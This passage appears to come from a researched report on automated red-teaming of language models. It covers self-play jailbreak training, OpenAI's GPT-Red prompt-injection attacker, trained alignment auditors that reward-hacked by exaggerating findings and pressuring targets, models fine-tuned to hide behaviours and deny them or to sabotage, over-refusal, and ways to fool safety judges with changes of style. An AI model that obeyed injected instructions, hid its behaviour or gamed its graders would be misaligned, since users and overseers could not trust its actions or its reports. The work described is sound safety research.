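Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the failure rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts and from 13.1% to 6.4% on HarmBench's adversarial prompts. The model answered 96.3% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 95.6%. The paper's claim of improvements of up to 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because one example is a fall from an already low 6.3% to 0.3% on plain harmful requests.

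Attacks that adapted to the target remained harder to stop. The attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, which keeps refining a prompt, but only from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns. Other judges graded these tests, so the gains don't depend on WildGuard alone.

Two comparisons help separate the effect of the attacks from that of the scorer. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model either by self-play or on a fixed set of attacks, both with the same scorer and some ordinary conversation data. Self-play was 17.33% better on average across the safety tests, and its failure rate on the disguised WildJailbreak prompts was 37.2% instead of 50.5%. In the second, they replaced WildGuard with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, when training a 7-billion-parameter model. The average gain was 4.0%, and the share of XSTest's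 harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 96.0% to 94.9%.

Fresh attacks apparently helped more than a better scorer, though the two comparisons used different models. WildGuard also graded many of the tests, which would tend to favour the model trained with it, so the 4.0% may be too low. More importantly, both scorers were good classifiers, so replacing one with the other shows little about how much harm a poor one would do.

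Self-play also kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed target, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, although the gap disappeared once both methods included the conversation data.

The results for harmless requests were less reassuring on other models. A version of Llama 3.1 that began with its safety training removed resisted far more attacks after self-play, but it answered only 80.6% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, down from 99.2%. Without private reasoning, it answered 47.0%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which also trains both sides by reinforcement learning, describes joint training as challenging because each model has several qualities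 to improve at once.

### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's attacker, which specialises in prompt injection. It writes indirect injections, like OpenAI's 2024 attacker, and also direct ones, which come from the user and try to override instructions from the developer. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of other models, which learned to resist it. One round works as follows:

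1. The training software chooses a task, a target and a goal for the attacker, such as making the target delete a directory or send a secret key to an outside address. It also fixes where the attack will go, usually in one tool response.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the target as often as its budget allows. After each try it can revise the attack, and it sometimes gets to see everything the target did.
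3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and a mix of code and LLM judges checks whether it obeys the rules.
4. The target reads the attack in the middle of its task and carries on. The software scores whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the target finished the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A failure is valid only if the attack passes the checks in step 3 and then reaches its goal. The rules stop GPT-Red from winning in ways no outsider could, such as rewriting a protected file or changing the format of a search tool. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0 even if it would have worked on the target. These checks reduce one kind of false success, but Wallace and colleagues give no error rate for them. They say only that they assessed the checks qualitatively and found them highly effective.

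The target is rewarded both for resisting the attack and for completing its task, because a model that did nothing would also resist. In one example, a user wants a PDF agenda for a children's football camp, and a search result tells the model to include a bank account for the fees. GPT-5.1 put the account in the PDF. A target that abandoned the PDF would resist the attack but fail the task, so it does best by ignoring the instruction and finishing the agenda. The task reward serves the same purpose as the helpfulness cut-off in MART's rounds, but it measures whether the work was finished.

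Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-Red with only one target tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Adding targets with different weaknesses made GPT-Red probe each one. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) had found a related effect in simple games from varying the attackers instead of the targets. A player trained against a larger group of opponents was harder for new opponents to exploit.

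OpenAI's best evidence that attacker strength matters comes from a smaller experiment. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three attackers: one that only followed a prompt, one that could also test its attacks on the target, and one that learned through self-play. The tasks and grading were of the same kind for all three. Training against the self-play attacker made the target most robust to direct injections held out from training, and robustness also rose fastest. Better attacks evidently gave the target more to learn from, though the paper shows the size of the robustness gains only in a chart.

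The full run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but do not say how many chips or hours it took.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from OpenAI's own copy of a public competition on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%.

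GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so it was not simply repeating attacks from training. But it could test and revise each attack on GPT-5.1 before submitting it. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without this access, and much better with it. Part of the gap between 84% and 13% therefore comes from practice on the target rather than from training. OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison in which people and GPT-Red had the same access and number of tries. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

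GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used attacks from the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, whose main version is called Sol. The results depend heavily on the test.

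| Test | Conditions | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Sol, environments held out from training | 99.95% |
| Fake reasoning | Attacks saved from an earlier attacker, which imitate the target's own private reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red can practise on the target, and the product's other safeguards are off | More than 96% |
| Unfamiliar indirect injections | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | From just over 50% to 89% |
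| Human attacks from the competition | Rerun on GPT-5.6 | 100% |

OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection test than its best model had four months earlier. Indirect injections remain more of a problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks worked on Sol, according to an August update of the model's documentation. The article notes that such rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

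The fourth row is probably the most informative. In one of its tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In others, they left a whole dataset or all coding tasks out of training. More than half of the attacks still failed in these tests, so the training taught the model something general, but it clearly won't have 99.95% protection everywhere.

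All these tests use attackers that had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red can adapt an attack by practising, but OpenAI doesn't report training any attacker further against GPT-5.6 itself. In SEAS, the target resisted old attackers very well, but the newest attacker still succeeded 74% of the time, at least according to the SEAS classifier. A retrained GPT-Red might therefore do much better against GPT-5.6 than the current one.

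### Is prompt injection easier to score?

In many injection tasks, software can check what happened, so no learned reward model is needed to estimate how bad the answer was. For example, it can check whether the vending machine's price is $0.50 or whether the agent has sent the key to the outside address. For direct injections, OpenAI uses tasks such as never revealing a PIN, and code searches the answer for the PIN.

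This removes a difficulty that Beutel and colleagues faced in 2024, when no single grader covered all the attacker's goals. It also makes false successes rarer. Only 0.05% of direct injections are graded as successful, so the graders wrongly flag at most about 1 in 2,000 safe answers, compared with estimates of about 1.7% to 6.5% for the judge in ARES. That bound doesn't limit how often OpenAI's graders miss an attack that worked, but code that looks for an exact PIN should seldom miss it unless the target encodes or splits the number.

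GPT-Red's direct-injection tasks grew out of *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training set that relies on answers code can check. Training GPT-5-Mini on it with newly generated attacks raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests. The gain in helpfulness matters because Guo and colleagues had identified over-refusal as a shortcut that models learn in this kind of training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses code to write the training answers themselves. It takes two conflicting instructions for processing a text and runs a program for each, which produces a preference pair whose label is known in advance.

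A grader written in code can still fail to match its author's intent. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the target must never use emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. A target trained on this verdict could learn to avoid Chinese whenever a developer bans emojis, which is a form of over-refusal. OpenAI later used attacks of this type as one of its tests, so some of the improvement on that test may come from learning the grader's quirks.

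Some injection tasks also need LLM judges, and jailbreaks depend on them more heavily. For these, Wallace and colleagues use a rubric that measures how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. In one example, the attacker asks about making a fictional perfume called VX, also the name of a nerve agent, and the judge has to decide how much of the answer would help someone make the nerve agent. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and, for example, only ask for a translation. This prevents false successes, where the target adds nothing dangerous but its answer still looks harmful. A second filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

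OpenAI's strongest results with GPT-Red are for direct injections, where code does most of the grading. This is consistent with scoring being the bottleneck for other attacks, but it isn't proof, because OpenAI also spent less effort training GPT-Red on jailbreaks and hasn't compared grading by code with other grading on the same attacks.

Checks in the environment also cover only the outcomes someone thought to specify. OpenAI reports in GPT-5.6's documentation that in coding tasks the model rarely goes beyond what the user intended, but does so more often than GPT-5.5. An agent that ignored every injected command but deleted files on its own initiative would pass a test that checks only whether it followed injected commands.

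### What OpenAI does not disclose

OpenAI does not say how many attacks it used to train GPT-5.6, or what share of the rewards came from code rather than LLM judges. It also gives no error rates for those judges and no weights for the two parts of the target's reward. It has kept GPT-Red private, which is understandable for a model built to attack others, but outsiders can't rerun the tests as a result.

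It also reports no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Comparisons with earlier models also reflect every other change OpenAI made, and some of those models had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. (The paper says this began with GPT-5.2, while the announcement says GPT-5.3.) The small self-play experiment is better controlled, but it varied only the attacker. Without a second experiment that varied the graders, OpenAI's results can't show whether the attacker or the graders mattered more.

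OpenAI says it tested for refusals of legitimate requests and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it publishes no figures. The claim is plausible for agents under attack, because they are rewarded for finishing the task. That reward is weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary questions that merely sound dangerous.

The human attacks in the last row of the table give limited evidence of the graders' mistakes. The automatic grading recorded only one success against GPT-5.6, and when someone at OpenAI read the answer, it turned out to be a grading error. Reportedly, 3.77% of indirect attacks still work on Sol, but OpenAI has not said how many of those successes a person has checked.

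## Anthropic's auditors and a bank's guardrail tests: attackers rewarded for false successes

The only human attack credited with beating GPT-5.6 had been graded incorrectly. An error like that only distorts a statistic in a finished test, but during training it also rewards the attacker for whatever produced it. Researchers at Anthropic and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both dealt with false successes in 2026. Anthropic's attackers learned to exaggerate their findings, while the bank's judge credited attacks with breaking rules they had not broken.

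### Auditors that exaggerated

An alignment auditor is a language model that questions another model to uncover hidden or unintended behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Developers use them to examine new models before release. An auditor does much the same job as an attacker model, but over many turns of conversation.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to be a better auditor. They began with two rewards that scored one investigation at a time. The first used a score from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing software, for how concerning a production model's behaviour looked. For the second, which was all or nothing, they planted a hidden behaviour in the target models' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

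The auditors hacked both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang later sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy. Auditors trained on the concern score pressured targets into confessing or failed outright, and those trained on the all-or-nothing reward became aggressive and manipulative.

A concern score rewards an alarming transcript whether the target's own tendencies or the auditor's pressure produced it, so an honest investigation of a well-behaved model scores low. The all-or-nothing reward has a different flaw. If every target is hiding something, an auditor that always claims to have found a problem will never accuse an innocent model.

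### Comparing investigations and adding innocent targets

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This removes errors that affect both scores equally. Suppose a dramatic scenario adds 3 points to any investigation's score. Two investigations that deserve 5 and 4 points would get 8 and 7, and the better one would still win. But if the judge also adds 2 points for exaggeration, and only the weaker investigation exaggerates, the weaker one wins 9 to 8. A comparison can still reward exaggeration, unless seeing a sound investigation next to an unsupported one leads the judge to penalize the missing evidence. Rosu and Wang found comparisons more robust than single scores, but this does not mean that auditors cannot hack them.

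They also added targets with no planted behaviour, which made up half of each training batch in the best version. For example, an odd answer might turn up in 80% of investigations of models with a hidden behaviour and 30% of investigations of models without one. An auditor that flags every target that gives this answer would never be wrong if all the targets had a hidden behaviour. If half of them had none, 27% of its flags would be false, and training could penalise them. The harmless prompts in Self-RedTeam served a similar purpose.

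After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives, and Rosu and Wang report that the innocent targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare. The best auditors also switched from pushing for a confession to running controlled experiments, in which they varied the framing and the scenario to map the target's reasoning.

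Even with a score of 99.6, many of the auditor's alarms could be false, because hidden behaviours are presumably much rarer in real models than in this training. Suppose the score means that the auditor raises a false alarm on 0.4% of models without hidden behaviours, and that it catches 70% of models with them. If 1 model in 100 has a hidden behaviour, about a third of the alarms would be false. That would still be good enough to decide which models people should examine more closely.

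The audits' realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although Rosu and Wang did not train for realism separately. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure it by showing a judge one audit and one real conversation and asking which is the test. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so perfectly realistic audits would score about 50%. If Rosu and Wang's scale is similar, a judge can still recognise most of their audits.

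Kissane and colleagues also provide some independent support for comparisons. When they asked a judge to rate single transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. Comparisons gave much smoother scores but did not remove the judge's bias. It still consistently rated real conversations about harmful subjects as less realistic than harmless ones.

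The trained auditor also did well on harder targets from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that Anthropic researchers fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours and deny them. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested their own auditing agent on these models, letting it submit up to ten guesses and counting a success if any was right. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an agent can find the behaviour at all, but it allows nine false accusations without penalty, so using it as a training reward would teach an auditor to make ten guesses every time. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent also wasted effort on false leads, since some of its tools produced signs of misalignment where there was none.

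An auditor has to be tested on many benign models to show how often it flags them falsely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. That is encouraging, but an auditor that falsely flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

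### What the bank requires of a reward

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that check requests and responses for violations of the bank's policies. The attacker was an open 21-billion-parameter model whose refusals another developer had largely removed. The researchers checked early results by hand and found that some of the attacker's successes were false. In some cases part of the system had failed, and in others the judge had misclassified a refusal or counted the wrong kind of violation.

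Liu and colleagues require a reward to have informativeness, validity and goal integrity. Informativeness means that the reward separates stronger attacks from weaker ones. Validity means that a success reflects what the guardrail did, not a fault in the measurement. Goal integrity means that the attack achieved its intended goal.

Informativeness matters because the bank's reward is group-relative, so the attacker learns nothing when every attack on a goal gets the same score. The bank therefore gives partial credit when a response engages with a harmful request without fully breaking the rule. Some of its systems also filter requests before the model answers. An attack that gets past this filter can earn an intermediate score even if the model then refuses, so the attacker can learn one step at a time.

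Failed measurements need their own safeguard. If the software counted a guardrail crash as a complete break, the attacker would learn to cause crashes. Counting it as a complete refusal is safer but still distorts training. If the other eleven attacks on the same goal each earned partial credit of 0.4, the attack with the failed measurement would get a training signal of about −1.7, although nobody knows whether it would have worked. The bank first marks such cases as refusals, so they can never count as successes, and then excludes them from training. In this example, the remaining eleven scores are equal, so the attacker correctly learns nothing from the group.

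Validity also depends on the attack itself. In one task, the attacker must get a particular piece of personal information past a detector. It can appear to succeed by leaving the information out or changing a digit in a phone number, because the detector then has nothing to find. The bank already withholds the reward unless the exact value is present, but this rule can reject a valid attack that writes the value in an unusual form.

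Liu and colleagues compared three ways of checking 800 of the attacker's prompts. A text-recognition system with a matching rule missed the value in 19% of the prompts that contained it and wrongly accepted 5.0% of invalid attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3.5% and wrongly accepted 3.0%. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that specialises in such decisions, missed 3.0% and wrongly accepted 2.5%.

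The bank also trains attackers to provoke over-refusal, using software that checks whether the target refused. This avoids judge errors about whether a refusal occurred, but the software can't determine whether the refusal was wrong. The goals would have to guarantee that the requests are harmless, or the attacker could be rewarded for asking for something the target should refuse.

### Credit for breaking the wrong rule

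Goal integrity fails when a response is bad, but not in the way the attacker was aiming for. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to get a chocolate cake recipe, but the target gives out someone's email address and phone number instead. This violates someone's privacy, but the attack still failed. Rewarding it would teach the attacker to collect phone numbers whatever the goal, much as OpenAI's 2024 attackers learned all-purpose prompts that satisfied a general classifier.

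Liu and colleagues found 274 cases in which Opus 4.8 had credited a break but its written explanation suggested that the response might have violated a different rule. One of the researchers read all 274 and confirmed that none had achieved the selected goal. Given the same cases, Jev rejected 223 (81.4%) and accepted the other 51.

These figures do not show how often Opus makes this mistake. The researchers looked for suspicious explanations, so the set leaves out errors that Opus explained convincingly, and a second reviewer might have disagreed about some cases. On ordinary recorded attacks, Jev rejected only about 34% of the breaks that Opus had credited, a much lower rate than in this set. The difference suggests that Jev was detecting something wrong with the 274 cases, rather than rejecting almost everything it judged.

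Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, offer a likely explanation for such mistakes. They gave 13 judges modified safety policies, for example one that allowed any mention of self-harm but banned any mention of sexual content. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Removing the original policy from the prompt barely changed their accuracy. The judges were apparently relying on the idea of safety they had learned in training.

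Alloula and colleagues tested judges with a deliberately absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it easily, but Claude models and one other model were wrong on 15% to 45% of prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but did not break the ball-sports rule. The bank's judge made the same kind of mistake in the 274 cases where it detected something bad but marked the wrong rule as broken. The Claude models in the experiment were older than Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's error rate may well be lower.

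Neutral labels may be a simple part of the remedy. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into class 1 and class 2, the judges followed the modified policies more than twice as well. A developer who wants a judge to apply one narrow rule could try this, but a judge that follows its instructions more readily will also follow mistaken ones.

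Sometimes the attacker's goal is not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier jailbreak study and finds questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, and answering two clearly would not. Even an accurate judge of compliance would count answers to those two as successful attacks, and a target model trained on them would learn to over-refuse.

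### Why agreement is not correctness

Calling Opus to judge every attack is also slow, so Liu and colleagues tested smaller judges on recorded attacks. One was Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters. It agreed with Opus's verdicts on 52.7% of the test cases before any training for the task, and on 92.3% after training on about 48,500 of Opus's verdicts.

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The reported precision and recall imply that Opus had credited a break in only about 21% of Laya's test cases, so a judge that always answered "no break" would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time. The untrained Laya agreed with Opus much less often than that.

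Jev and the trained Laya may have been about equally good at predicting Opus's verdicts, even though only Laya had trained on them. Jev agreed with Opus less often, 80.3% of the time, but its precision and recall imply that about 57% of the cases in its sample were breaks. If its error rates stayed the same on a sample like Laya's, it would agree with Opus about 92% of the time, almost the same rate as Laya.

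Neither percentage measures how often the smaller judge is right. Suppose Opus is correct on 90% of cases and Laya agrees with it on 92.3%. Laya's accuracy could be anywhere from 82.3%, if Opus is right every time they disagree, to 97.7%, if Laya is. A perfect judge would agree with Opus on only 90% of cases, so it would score lower than Laya on this measure.

Because Laya was trained on Opus's verdicts, the lower part of that range is more likely than it would be for an independent judge. Laya can learn any systematic error in those verdicts, such as treating any privacy violation as a success. Its input includes the attack category, the prompt and the response, but not the policy document needed to detect some of these errors. Liu and colleagues report no result for Laya on the 274 false successes, so there is no evidence that Laya, the small judge with the highest agreement, avoids Opus's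 known mistakes.

They also did not test a replacement judge during training. Jev might stop attackers from being rewarded for the wrong goal, but it would also withhold the reward for about a third of the breaks that Opus credits, and nobody knows how many of those are genuine. A lower threshold would recover some of them. An attacker might also learn to exploit Jev's weaknesses. Recorded attacks cannot reveal these because the attacker wrote them to satisfy a different judge.

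Agreement among several judges has similar limits. *A Coin Flip for Safety* averages the scores of four judges and still finds no clear relationship with human ratings of harm. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't help much either. On responses from one Llama model, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%. But the test included only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals, so judges would do better on an ordinary mix of responses.

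### Changes of style

A scorer can also misjudge a response because of how it is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. They had another language model rewrite the answers in different styles, and human annotators confirmed that the rewriting almost never changed whether an answer was harmful. They also made changes meant to fool the judges while leaving the harmful content in place.

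| Judge | Harm missed, original answers | Harm missed, story style | Harm missed, most effective manipulation | False alarms, original answers | False alarms, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 12% | 6% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers but also the easiest to fool deliberately. A stronger version of one method raised the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier missed to 94%, although the classifier looks relatively resistant to manipulation in the table. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each one counts for 2 percentage points and only the large differences between judges mean much.

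Several loops described earlier depended on these judges. ARES used a version of ShieldGemma to filter prompts, and Self-RedTeam used WildGuard as its reward. A target trained on WildGuard's verdicts could in principle learn to give harmful answers that WildGuard misses. Nothing suggests that this happened in Self-RedTeam, where other judges also measured the improvement, but developers should check for it in longer training runs.

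Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a more tightly controlled test. They added fixed text before or after 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, without changing the replies themselves. One kind of added text made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Another kind made Llama Guard 4, a more recent version of Meta's safety classifier, change 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. Random variation doesn't explain these results, because verdicts changed less than 1% of the time when GPT-4o-mini repeatedly judged the same text without the addition and when Llama Guard 4 did so with it.

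The nine additions had little effect on other judges. None changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, and the text that so often led GPT-4o-mini to the wrong verdict changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Sensitivity to style is therefore a fault of particular judges rather than of automatic scoring in general.

The grading instructions also made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, the share of changed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions already included a warning not to be misled by tone, so developers cannot assume that such a warning works without testing it.

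Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini still changed 18.2% of its correct verdicts. The errors clustered by subject, affecting 46% of its verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of the 17 on malware and hacking. A target model trained on such verdicts could become safer with computer code but remain unsafe with persuasive writing.

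Almost all these errors were failures to detect harm. When Zhou and colleagues tried to make refusals look dangerous, no LLM judge or safety classifier changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts, though a crude filter that searched for refusal phrases changed all of them. On this evidence, style alone is more likely to make the attacker's reward miss a real success than count a false one. Two people labelled a sample of 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabelled a harmful answer as a refusal, so the changed verdict was correct.

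### Comparisons have biases too

Earlier judges were worse, and their mistakes are relevant to Anthropic's decision to use comparisons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models released up to mid-2024 to choose the safer of two answers. When the answers were identical except that one began with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version, although the right verdict was a tie. In a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

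A reward with this bias could make harmful answers look safer and encourage over-refusal. The order in which answers are shown can also bias any comparison. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, swapping the order changed the win rate by 29 points. Developers can show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments, but this doesn't correct a preference for apologies.

Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably harder to fool. Panels of several models did better than single judges on agreement and robustness, but even the best panel was still sensitive to superficial features. These models are now out of date. The newer results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that some judges have improved a great deal, while others still have similar weaknesses.

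### Attackers that get many tries

An attacker can benefit from a judge's errors without understanding them, simply by trying many times. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 12 failed attacks is about 22%. In 100 failed attacks, it is about 87%.

Optimising attacks directly against a judge may make its verdicts less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares GCG, an attack that searches for useful strings of characters, with a version that also uses a judge's feedback. JailJudge scored 64% at separating harmful from harmless responses for ordinary GCG and 48% for the version with feedback. This comparison involved one target and one judge, so it is only suggestive. But across several attacks, human readers did not find the responses clearly more harmful as optimisation continued, which is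 what one would expect if some of the optimisation went into satisfying the judge.

Comparisons between attackers or targets also become unreliable. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second. A developer who saw only the measured rates would conclude that the second system was safer.

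Separate human checks for each attacker and target would reveal this, but the judge's overall accuracy would not. For attacks that rely on many tries, *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one was flagged correctly. This helps less when the same weakness in the judge produces all the flags, and a trained attacker is especially likely to find such a weakness.

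## What a good safety scorer costs to build and run

Checking a judge separately for every attacker and target takes people's time, and the other ways to improve a scorer also cost money. Developers pay to label training examples, train the scorer, and run it on every response. A method that looks cheap may lower one of these costs by raising another, or may rely on work that someone else paid for.

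### Paying people for labels

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 166,800 preference comparisons and safety labels for 265,000 answers to build *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the preference dataset used in the *CleanRM* and *ARES* experiments. Language models wrote all the answers and about 78% of the prompts, so most of the human work was judging.

Twenty-eight full-time workers in Beijing checked each answer against 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, then compared pairs of answers for safety and helpfulness. They earned an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage, so a 40-hour week for the whole team cost $9,000 to $10,200 in wages. If each of the roughly 432,000 judgments took two minutes, the job would take about 14,400 hours and cost $123,000 at the midpoint of that wage range. At $150 an hour, which a later Anthropic project paid safety researchers,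 the same hours would cost about $2.2 million. Labels are much more expensive when judging an answer takes expert knowledge, for example of how pathogens spread.

The workers' labels also needed checking. In an earlier project, human inspectors checked about 10% of the labels and became the main bottleneck, so Ji and colleagues gave much of this work to GPT-4. It suggested labels before the workers decided, then inspected 20% of the finished work. Batches in which fewer than 80% of the labels passed went back to the workers. Human inspectors then sampled 10% of the rest and researchers another 5% to 10%, and both required at least 85% to pass.

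Agreement between the groups ranged from 82% to 88%. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the workers did (83.8%). This suggests that GPT-4 could have replaced many of the workers at a much lower cost. But the workers had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so their judgments were not independent of it.

If two people each make errors on a share *e* of yes-or-no labels, independently of each other, they agree with probability

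$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

At 85% agreement, one person's error rate, *e*, is about 8%. A majority vote of three people would reduce the error rate to about 2% at three times the cost, and a vote of five would reduce it to about 0.5% at five times the cost. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous answers.

Ji and colleagues used the labels to train a safety classifier, which caught 94% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7.65% of safe ones. Llama Guard 2 did worse, catching 87% and wrongly flagging 10.7%. But the new classifier still isn't accurate enough for the later rounds of an attack-and-repair loop. If 2% of 10,000 attacks succeed in such a round, it would flag 188 successful attacks and about 750 failed ones, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. Some of the apparent false alarms may be mistakes in the test labels, but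 a developer would have to pay for more careful labelling to find out.

Improving label quality may be a better use of a labeling budget than collecting more labels. *CleanRM* greatly improved safety on this dataset with a small number of clean labels, while the gold-reward experiments suggest that ten times as many comparisons would help only a little.

### Labels from written rules and other models

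Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) is a family of reward models from the company Skywork AI. People verified only some of the preference pairs, and language models used those as a guide for curating the rest. The developers collected 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. At two minutes a pair, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to label the 26 million.

Developers can also start from written rules. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first released in 2025, block conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid, and a language model writes training examples to match it. When the policy changes, developers can edit the list and generate new examples. OpenAI's rule-based rewards needed only 518 human-labelled answers, about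 17 hours of work at two minutes each.

Someone still has to know what a safety classifier should detect. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red-teaming, during which it developed a set of warning signs for a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic then trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, and it caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons queries with no false positives. Generating these prompts was probably much easier than deciding what they should contain.

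### Training costs in ARES

One pass of *ARES* took about 13 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 104 GPU-hours.

| Stage | Hours | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 4,000 failures | 9 | 72 | 69% |
| Repairing the reward model | 2.5 | 20 | 19% |
| Training the target | 1.5 | 12 | 12% |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run would cost about $208 and correcting the reward model $40. Finding the errors took 3.6 times as much computing as correcting the reward model, and the search for errors was also the expensive part of Adv-RM.

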